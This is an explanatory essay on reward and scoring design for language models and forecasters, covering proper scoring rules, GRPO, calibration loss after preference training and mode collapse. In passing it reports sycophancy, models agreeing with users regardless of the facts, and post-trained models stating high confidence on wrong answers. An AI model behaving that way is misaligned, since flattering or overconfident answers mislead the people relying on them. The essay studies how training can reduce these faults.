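# Rewarding correct low-prior answers without training reckless contrarianism

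## What it means to reward an unlikely answer fairly

A scoring scheme assigns numbers to answers. Weather services use such schemes to judge forecasters, and AI developers use them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In training, the number serves as a reward, and the developer adjusts the model so that highly rewarded answers become more common. Designing the scheme is fairly easy when the expected answer is also correct. It is harder when expert opinion, other models' answers or the model's own habits make the correct answer look unlikely. The scheme has to reward departures from the common view enough that the model has reason to look beyond it, but not so much that the model learns to gamble on unlikely answers.

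Suppose a question has two candidate answers, a favourite and an outsider, and one of them is correct. The consensus gives the favourite 90% and the outsider 10%. Consensus here means the distribution of answers or probabilities from a reference group, such as a market, a set of experts or a set of model samples. After considering the evidence and the consensus, a model gives the favourite 70% and the outsider 30%. What should it answer, and how much reward should it get for that answer?

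### Two ways of being right against the consensus

Suppose the consensus gives the outsider a 10% chance of being correct and a model gives it 30%. The model disagrees with the consensus only about how sure to be. It still thinks the favourite is more likely, so if it has to name one answer, it should name the favourite. If the evidence had instead led it to give the outsider 60%, it should name the outsider. A model should name the outsider only when it believes the outsider is more likely than the favourite, however much the consensus has underrated it.

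Reckless contrarianism means giving low-prior answers more often, or with more confidence, than their chance of being right warrants. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model believes the low-prior one is 30% likely to be right. The model is reckless if it gives that answer, or if it states the answer's probability as 60%. Over a hundred such questions, always giving the low-prior answer would yield about 30 correct answers, while always giving the other would yield about 70. If the model instead believes the low-prior answer is 60% likely to be right, giving it is fine, but claiming 95% confidence would be reckless.

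A single outcome cannot show which models are reckless, because an outsider with a 30% chance will sometimes win and make the reckless model look brilliant. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated what happens when forecasters are judged only on such cases. They compared a forecaster who used all the available information with an "extremist" who had the same information but always added a large constant to the forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the informed forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. When they counted only roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35. Similarly, if a developer in the example scored only the questions that the outsider won, the best strategy would be to declare the outsider the winner every time.

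Developers have met this problem while trying to reduce sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user regardless of the facts. If the user is wrong in every training example, the model is always rewarded for disagreeing. The training data in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) therefore pair each user who holds a wrong opinion with one who holds the right opinion, to keep the model from learning to always disagree. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) measured how far a user's hint shifts a model's yes-or-no answer on contested debate questions. A reasoning template in which models considered the opposite hint brought most of them close to neutral. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned slightly against the user, leaned further that way with the template. Better evidence cannot explain this lean, because the questions have no agreed answer.

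Training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to keep a correct answer when a user merely objects. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of abandoning correct answers fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its rate of correcting wrong answers when the user supplied real evidence also fell, by about 50 points. This damage was common in their results but not inevitable, since the same training improved both behaviours on a dataset of obscure facts.

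### Three senses of "low prior"

A low-prior answer is one that looks unlikely before anyone weighs the evidence on the question at hand. It can look unlikely by three standards.

One way to measure how likely an answer is for a model is to ask it the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, did this with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. For three of their problems, the chance that a single attempt passed the tests was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, so Codex solved the hardest of the three about once in 200 attempts. That rarity reflects the model's tendencies, and a programmer might find the same solution obvious.

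An answer can also be unlikely by the standard of a crowd, as when a market or a panel of experts gives the outsider a 10% chance. The crowd's low estimate carries information that the model's own habits may not, because members of the crowd may have seen evidence the model lacks. The 30% in the example therefore has to be the model's belief after it has taken the consensus into account.

The remaining standard is the base rate, the frequency of an answer among similar cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a person's birthday. If you know nothing about the person, each date has a chance of about 1 in 365. Someone who has read the birth certificate can rightly put nearly all their probability on one date without being daring.

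The three standards can disagree. A model that has absorbed a popular myth may repeat it in 90% of its samples even though every expert rejects it. A bonus for the correct answer, which is rare in the samples but common among experts, would then help the model learn what is already in textbooks. The 10% in the example can refer to any of the three standards without changing the arithmetic, but the behavior that the bonus encourages depends on which one it is.

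### How rewards change a model

Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, researchers treat it as a policy, a probability distribution over the answers it may produce. An answer's propensity is the probability that the model produces it. Propensity differs from belief, since a model may believe that the outsider has a 30% chance of winning and still never name it.

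Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by repeating a short cycle. The model produces an answer, and a verifier, which is a program or judge that decides whether an answer is correct, compares it with a key or runs it against tests. In the simplest case, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. An algorithm then changes the model's internal parameters slightly, making answers like the rewarded ones more probable and answers like the unrewarded ones less so. Over many cycles, the model moves toward whatever earns the highest average reward. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), this method is now the standard way to improve mathematical reasoning.

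The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, needs a second trained model to estimate the expected reward on a question. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the estimate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, used groups of 16. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, and how strongly. Further terms limit the size of each step and keep the model close to a reference version of itself.

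Suppose that 2 of 16 samples name the outsider, and the outsider is correct. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each outsider answer has an advantage of about +2.65 and each favourite answer about −0.38. If the favourite is correct instead, each outsider answer gets about −2.65. GRPO therefore already pushes harder on answers that are rare in the group, up when they are correct and down when they are wrong. Over many such questions, if the outsider is correct 30% of the time, the average push on an outsider answer is 0.3 × 2.65 − 0.7 × 2.65, or about −1.06. If it is correct 60% of the time, the average is about +0.53.

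GRPO can also miss the outsider altogether. If all 16 samples name the same answer, they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. When the outsider's propensity is 10%, it is missing from about 19% of groups, which then supply no signal. At a propensity of 1%, it is missing from about 85%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points to the same difficulty on hard problems, since those that most require new ways of reasoning supply no signal.

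Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to test whether a model can produce a rare answer at all. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives the formula pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, where each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. If a model gives the correct answer 10% of the time, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is 65%. In practice p is unknown, and substituting the observed success rate gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues therefore drew n samples, counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that a random choice of k among the n would include at least one of them. With one success in ten samples, this method gives a pass@5 of 50%, while substituting the observed rate into the formula gives 41%.

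In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning had higher pass@k than their base models when k was small, but lower pass@k once k reached the tens or hundreds. This suggests that training concentrated the policy on answers it could already find and made some rare correct answers even rarer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k also counts correct final answers reached through faulty reasoning. When the reasoning had to be correct too, the trained models kept their lead at every k.

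The objection is especially strong in the two-answer example. A model that chooses between the favourite and the outsider at random, with equal probability, has a pass@10 of 99.9%. Pass@k doesn't penalise wrong answers as long as one of the k attempts is correct, so it can show that a model is able to produce the outsider, but not that it can distinguish the cases where the outsider is correct.

### Scoring a stated probability

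A model can express a belief of 30% only if it is allowed to state a probability, and the score must then depend on that probability. A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

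The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If a model believes that the outsider's chance is p and reports r, it expects a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) reflects uncertainty that no report can remove. The term (r − p)² penalizes reporting something other than the belief, and it is zero only when r equals p. With a belief of 30%, the average loss is 0.21 for the honest report and 0.21 + 0.04, or 0.25, for copying the consensus at 10%.

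The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what turned out to be true. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who gives the truth zero probability scores minus infinity. Some authors reverse the sign of one score or the other, which makes no real difference. The table gives the expected scores for several reports, using natural logarithms.

| Report for the outsider | Brier, belief 30% | Log, belief 30% | Brier, belief 60% | Log, belief 60% |
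|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.49 | −1.42 |
| 30% | **0.21** | **−0.61** | 0.33 | −0.87 |
| 60% | 0.30 | −0.79 | **0.24** | **−0.67** |
| 90% | 0.57 | −1.64 | 0.33 | −0.98 |

Both rules reward justified dissent without a bonus for originality. When the outsider wins, a model that reported 30% has a Brier score of 0.49 and a model that copied the 10% consensus has a score of 0.81, so the dissenter gains 0.32. When the favourite wins, the dissenter loses 0.08. On average, the dissenter gains 0.04 per question if the outsider's real chance is 30%, and loses 0.04 if it is 10%. Subtracting the consensus's score gives a consensus-relative score, and as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, subtracting other people's scores leaves the incentive for honesty intact.

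Proper scores also reward calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. When a calibrated model gives the outsider a 30% chance, the outsider wins about three times in ten. But a forecaster can be calibrated just by quoting the base rate every time. If the consensus gives the outsider a 10% chance on each of 100 questions, and the outsider wins 10 of them, the consensus is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed model might put the outsider at 30% on 25 of these questions and at about 3% on the other 75, and be perfectly calibrated as well. Its average Brier score would be 0.077, against 0.09 for the consensus. So a model can be justified in disagreeing with an unbiased crowd if it can distinguish cases that the crowd lumps together.

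### What a 1-or-0 reward leaves out

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses no stated probability. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0. If a model gives the outsider a 30% chance of being correct and names it in a share s of its attempts, its expected reward is 0.7 − 0.4s, which is highest when s is zero. Naming the outsider 30% of the time, in line with the belief, gives an expected reward of 0.58, compared with 0.70 for always naming the favourite. If the model gives the outsider a 60% chance, the best share is one. The best strategy is therefore always to name the likeliest answer, whether the model gives it a 51% or a 99% chance.

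This reward favours a model that gives the low-prior answer when it has good grounds to think that answer more likely than the favourite, whatever the crowd thinks. But it gives no credit for raising that answer's probability from 10% to 30%, because the model names the favourite either way. It also penalizes a wild guess no more than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, "I don't know" is never the best response.

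In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a question-answering dataset with the 1-or-0 reward, then asked it to state its confidence. On six other datasets, its accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, while its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On the original dataset, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but accuracy there was 63%, so a model that claimed near-certainty on every answer would have the same error. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO with a correctness reward raised another model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on wrong answers.

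One repair, proposed by Kalai and colleagues, keeps the verifier but tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A wrong answer is penalised t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, so a model that gives the outsider a 30% chance expects +0.4 from naming the favourite and −0.4 from naming the outsider. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and naming the favourite has an expected value of −0.2, so the model should abstain. A model that had adopted the consensus figure of 90% would have answered. The penalty therefore gives some credit for justified doubt, but it only separates beliefs above the threshold from those below it. Including a stated confidence in the reward allows a finer distinction, under conditions that *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works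 out.

A scheme for rewarding unlikely answers must meet two requirements. First, it must reward justified dissent. A model that assigns an unlikely answer a 30% chance of being correct should have a higher expected reward if it reports 30% than if it copies 10%, and a model that assigns it a 60% chance should have a higher expected reward if it chooses that answer. Second, the scheme must penalize confident error. If the model assigns the answer a 30% chance, choosing it or reporting 60% should lower the expected reward, and the loss should grow with the certainty the model claims. It is easy to meet one requirement at the expense of the other. For example, dividing the reward for a correct answer by its propensity can favor a rare answer that is probably wrong.

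## Preference-trained chat models: lost calibration and lost variety

A base model, which is a language model that has only been pre-trained, continues a text much as the documents it learned from would. Developers usually turn it into a chat assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then training it on human preferences. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the preference stage. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores any response by how much raters would like it. The chat model then learns by reinforcement learning to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the same kind of comparisons, without a separate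 reward model.

Preference training rewards a correct low-prior answer only if raters prefer it. It adds no reward for an answer that seemed unlikely beforehand, so preference-trained models show what happens to low-prior answers by default.

### How far a reward can move the odds

Developers don't let the model chase reward freely, because it could drift into incoherent text. They subtract a penalty for leaving the original model, so that training maximizes

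average reward − β × KL(new model, original model).

The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the original. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its original probability. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

At the best trade-off, the quantity reward − β·log(new probability / original probability) must be the same for every answer. If one answer had a higher value than another, shifting a little probability toward it would raise the total. Solving for the new probability gives

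new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β).

This exponential tilt is a standard result. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses it to work out what a perfectly trained model would do.

Suppose the original model gives the favourite 90% of the time and the outsider 10%, so the odds are 9 to 1. Training multiplies these odds by exp((favourite's reward − outsider's reward)/β). If raters like both answers equally, the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, whatever β is. The odds become even only if the outsider's reward is higher by β·ln 9, or about 2.2β. With β at 0.1, that is 0.22 points.

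GX-Chen and colleagues checked the parity condition in a small simulation with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1.0 but started out about seven times less likely. The formula predicted that the model would switch to preferring the better answer once β fell below 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10. They also point out that a small β magnifies reward differences. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

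Even a perfectly accurate reward would not make the model's answers match its beliefs. Suppose raters always recognize the correct answer and give it a reward of 1 and the other answer 0. Over many questions that look alike to the model, each answer's average reward is then its chance of being right. If the outsider is right 30% of the time, the favourite's average reward is 0.4 higher, and with β at 0.1, training raises the odds that the model names the favourite from 9 to 1 to about 490 to 1. If the outsider is right 60% of the time, its average reward is 0.2 higher, but the trained model names it only 45% of the time. The model names the outsider more often than the favourite only when the outsider's chance of being right exceeds 61%. A smaller β lowers this threshold, but at 0.01 the model would name the likelier answer practically every time in both cases.

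Real training can reduce variety more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to print either 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. The optimum keeps the model's original odds, yet all but one of the ordinary runs, over a range of β values, ended up printing only one number, usually the 1 that the original model favoured. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this kind of collapse to maximising expected reward itself, which gives larger updates to answers the model already produces often.

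GX-Chen and colleagues derive their remedy from the parity condition. They raise the reward of each good answer by the amount it needs to match the most probable good answer in the sample. If both answers in the example were acceptable, the outsider would get an extra β·ln 9. If only the outsider is correct, it is already the most probable good answer, so it gets no bonus. The method therefore spreads probability among correct answers without adding reward for wrong ones, provided the reward distinguishes the two. With this change, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

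### Raters' preference for familiar text

In practice raters tend to prefer familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the correctness and overall helpfulness of responses separately. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses, matching each pair on prompt and correctness rating, and measured how probable each response was under two base models. Raters tended to give the more probable response a higher helpfulness rating. The strength of this effect, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the other.

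They model the reward as the response's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its original probability. Putting this reward into the tilt formula raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α is half of β, the power is 1.5, and odds of 9 to 1 become 9^1.5, or 27 to 1, even though the two answers are equally good. The less likely answer's share falls from 10% to 3.6%, and the true reward advantage it needs to become equally likely rises from 2.2β to 3.3β. In the case above with accurate rewards and β at 0.1, it would have to be right 66% of the time, instead of 61%, to become the more likely answer.

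The power of 1.5 is only an illustration. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) and from a helpfulness scale, so dividing their 0.57 by a training run's β would not give a meaningful exponent. Responses matched on correctness can also differ in other ways, such as clarity, so raters may be partly right to prefer probable text. And because the measurement concerns the wording of a whole response, raters may penalize an unusual claim in ordinary prose less than an ordinary claim in strange prose.

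Reward models have a similar bias. Christian and colleagues gave ten open reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies of about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The models overvalued frequent tokens. These were questions of taste, so the result does not show that reward models give rare facts lower scores. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more comparisons won't remove the preference, because a perfect estimate of what raters like still includes their preference for the conventional.

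### Confidence before and after training

Base models are surprisingly well calibrated. Pre-training scores a model's next-token predictions with the log score, a proper scoring rule. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that this also calibrates the model's probabilities for whole answers, grouped by meaning. If a model gave its usual answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer was right 60% of the time, slightly lowering the answer's probability would improve the model's score, and pre-training should make such an easy improvement.

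To test this, they drew 50 answers to each question in two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, which ranged from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, were well calibrated. Base models that reasoned step by step were not, which fits the theory, because such a model cannot predict its own answer before reasoning. The theory also doesn't predict good calibration on TruthfulQA, a dataset built on common misconceptions. A base model may therefore be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident where the popular answer is wrong.

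The comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training in OpenAI's 2023 report is the best-known early evidence that post-training undoes this calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the finding that instruction tuning and preference training hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison on six newer open models. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the four options. The table compares the base models with the instruction-tuned versions in their usual chat format.

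| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated. Their Brier scores also worsened, so by this proper scoring rule the overconfidence outweighed the gain in accuracy. Most of the increase in calibration error came from training, which added 0.13 on average, while the chat format added another 0.03.

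These models went through several kinds of training between the two measurements, so the table doesn't show which kind harmed calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral. The base version and the version with SFT alone were better calibrated, while the one that also had DPO was clearly miscalibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained the same Qwen3 4B model on identical data in three ways. SFT kept it well calibrated, but DPO and GRPO did not. In the DPO pairs, the preferred response was the label from the training data, and the rejected one was a random wrong option or, for open questions, a blank. Raters' preferences played no part in these pairs, so a bias toward familiar text cannot fully explain overconfidence. SFT does not always preserve calibration either, since *BaseCal* (2026) refers to earlier work that found overconfidence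 after instruction tuning as well as after preference training.

Reward models add their own bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that Leng and colleagues (2025) found reward models often favour responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. Suppose the original model words an answer confidently or cautiously with equal probability, and the reward model gives confident wording an extra 0.2. With β at 0.1, the tilt formula implies that the trained model uses the confident wording about seven times as often as the cautious one. The bonus is the same for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't train the model to limit confident wording to answers it has good grounds for.

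Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a related pattern in the trained models. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, presented as either the model's own reply or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. When the models stated a percentage, they were on average 18 points more confident in the answer when it was presented as their own. Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

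Calibration shows signs of recovering in newer commercial models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models for an answer and a probability on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which nobody could answer without direct access to a particular object or event. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, Opus 4.5 scored 0.149, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and slightly ahead of the one human tested, at 0.105. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, accuracy rose only from 74.5% to 76.0% while calibration error halved from 0.14 to 0.07, so most of the improvement came from better calibration. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models tested, had the worst score, 0.367, with 55% accuracy and a calibration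 error of 0.34.

Results on harder tasks are less encouraging. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the models it tested. GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008 at the highest confidence level, so its near-certain judgments were reliable.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested still newer models on an easy chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and got 97.1% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89.3% at the same accuracy. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated 97.8% but got only 84.3% right. On 41 harder questions about financial documents, GPT-5.6-sol got about 83% right even when it saw only the relevant files, and Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence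 whether they were right or wrong.

None of these tests of commercial models includes the base versions, which the companies do not offer for comparison. The improvement may mean that preference training now does less damage, or that later training repairs it.

### How much variety disappears

A model can also stop producing low-prior answers altogether. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the acceptable answers. GX-Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues as early evidence that reinforcement learning after pre-training improves quality but reduces diversity. Sinha and colleagues cite both that study and a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues for the same loss of diversity in chat models.

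Zhang and colleagues measured the loss of variety at each training stage of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released the intermediate versions. They had each version continue poems many times, converted the continuations into numerical representations of meaning, and calculated their average dissimilarity. Out of a maximum of 100%, the base model scored 45.4%, the SFT version 20.8%, and the DPO version 10.8%. Each stage removed about half of the remaining variety, so the larger absolute drop came from SFT, before any preference training. They also give an example from a chat model, which was asked three times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," and each time wrote about a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold.

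Other studies put the main loss of variety at other stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the stage with the largest loss differs between model families, and that some models' outputs are more varied than the human texts they should resemble. Repetition can also come from the training data rather than from raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* mentions a case in which researchers traced one model's recurring character Elias and his lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

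The result also depends on how variety is measured. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on chat prompts with GRPO and a reward model. Variety in word sequences rose from 0.41 to 0.50, while variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The number of functionally different answers hardly changed, from 4.01 to 3.96. More varied wording is therefore weak evidence that a model still gives different answers.

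The model can often still produce the missing answers. *Verbalized Sampling* uses a prompt that asks for several responses together with their probabilities. With this prompt, the Tulu model kept a poem diversity of about 30% after DPO, roughly two-thirds of the base model's level. Asking for a single answer reveals much less of this variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose uniformly among several options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. For some requests, the odds between options were over a million to one. A user who asks the same question ten times may therefore get the most likely answer every time, even if the model would list a less likely one when asked for alternatives.

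*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites research in which panels of different models also gave similar answers to open-ended questions. Agreement among such models is weaker evidence against a dissenting answer than the same number of independent votes would be, because it may come from similar training.

### Whether the lost answers were correct

Losing variety is harmless if the lost answers were wrong, but a model can also lose correct answers while its accuracy rises. Suppose the outsider is correct on 30 of 100 questions like the one in the example. A model that can't tell which 30 these are, and names the outsider 10% of the time, gets 66 right on average: 63 with the favourite and 3 with the outsider. If raters' taste for familiar text shifts its odds of naming the favourite to 27 to 1, it gets between 68 and 69 right, but its correct outsider answers drop from 3 to about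 1.

If the outsider is instead correct on 60 of the 100 questions, the same shift lowers the score from 42 to about 41. The loss is larger over repeated attempts. On a question where the outsider is correct, pass@10 falls from 65% to 30%. Average accuracy can therefore rise, as it did in all six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, even when correct low-prior answers become much rarer.

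Many diversity measures cannot detect such a loss. Measuring how much poems differ, for example, does not test correctness. Counting different answers to factual questions doesn't test it either. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports Liu's finding that 40 to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers with only one meaning after preference training. Because TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, that one meaning could be the truth or the myth, and the count would be the same either way.

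Some experiments do separate correctness from variety. In a number task by GX-Chen and colleagues, 1 and 2 both earned full reward. A run that ended up printing only 1 had lost half the correct answers, but its reward stayed near the maximum. This is direct evidence that training can remove correct answers, although the model did not have to discover any answers in this task.

Zhang and colleagues tested models on 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state." They measured the share of a model's answers that were correct and the share of all correct answers that appeared in 100 responses. Nearly all the answers were correct under every prompt. But when asked directly, models kept naming a few states, such as California and Texas, and covered fewer of the correct answers than when asked for a list with probabilities. The experiment compares prompts on models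 that had already finished training, so it does not measure how many answers the training removed.

The step-by-step results of Nakkiran and colleagues show a case where losing variety is harmless. When base models reasoned before answering grade-school arithmetic problems, their answers were scattered, but the most common answer was almost always right. Most of the variety consisted of mistakes, so a model that kept only its most common answer would lose almost nothing.

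## Human forecasters: credit for bold calls and prizes for the winner

Preference training gives a chat model no extra reward for a correct answer that seemed unlikely. People who judge human forecasters often reward such answers too much. Newspapers celebrate the economist who foresaw a crash, and contest organisers give one prize to whoever finishes first. Researchers have worked out how each practice distorts forecasts and how to credit justified dissent without that distortion.

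### Praise for rare hits

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), business-school researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that correctly predicting an extreme event may indicate poor judgment. Their formal model, two laboratory experiments and analysis of professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists all supported this conclusion.

*The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's business school, NYU Stern, gives the reasoning behind the model. Extreme outcomes are very rare, so a forecaster who uses all the available information seldom predicts one. Forecasters who overreact to signals predict extreme outcomes more often, so they also get more of them right.

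Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose an outcome varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and forecasters see a reading of it with equally variable noise added. A careful forecaster predicts half the reading, which is the best forecast, while an overreacting forecaster predicts the full reading. Outcomes above 2 occur about 2.3% of the time, and the overreacting forecaster predicts about 64% of them, compared with 6% for the careful one. Counting only these hits would favor the overreacting forecaster, even though their average squared error is twice as large and only 18% of their predictions above 2 come true, compared with 61% of the careful forecaster's.

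The survey data show the same pattern. Denrell and Fang's study covered about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005, according to a Boston Globe article quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). They defined an extreme outcome as one 20% above or below the average prediction. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes had by far the worst overall record. In a Harvard Business Review interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell says this analyst had six such successes, and that his forecasts missed the actual outcomes by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the other experts.

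Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, whose forecast was the closest in the last period of the data. Sohn had predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited an intuition he had formed while visiting a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

An unsigned post on the blog Daily Speculations objects that three years of data are too few and that the reported correlation of 0.53 between extreme predictions and average error is partly built into the measure. The second objection has some force, because economists who often stray far from the average prediction tend to have larger errors unless they have unusually good information. The correlation suggests that these economists mostly lacked such information, but it can't show that all bold forecasters lack it. In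 the interview, Denrell says that successful bold predictions do not signal competence at all, which is a stronger claim than the one in the paper's abstract. In the invented example, the careful forecaster's rare extreme predictions are usually right. So a bold call can be good evidence if the forecaster makes few of them and someone also counts the misses.

The same problem appears in the 100 questions from the first section. The outsider wins 10 of them, and the better-informed forecaster gives it a 30% chance on 25 questions and much less on the rest. If this forecaster has to name one answer per question, they do best by always naming the favourite, which gives 90 correct answers and no surprising successes. A rival with the same beliefs who names the outsider on those 25 questions gets seven or eight surprising successes but only about 80 correct answers in total.

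### Scores that depend on which outcome occurs

Lerch and colleagues call the general problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy. This is how the extremist in their simulation beat the informed forecaster on the largest outcomes, even when both gave full probability distributions. Over all cases, the average log-score penalty was 5.90 for the extremist and 1.22 for the informed forecaster, but on the largest outcomes it was 1.88 for the extremist and 2.30 for the informed forecaster.

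The dilemma depends on how predictable the outcome is. When the informed forecaster in the simulation could predict outcomes closely, they won on the extreme cases too. The extremist won only when outcomes were hard to predict, as inflation and earthquakes generally are.

After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for not warning the public. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A seismologist who expects to be prosecuted for failing to warn the public has a strong reason to issue warnings constantly.

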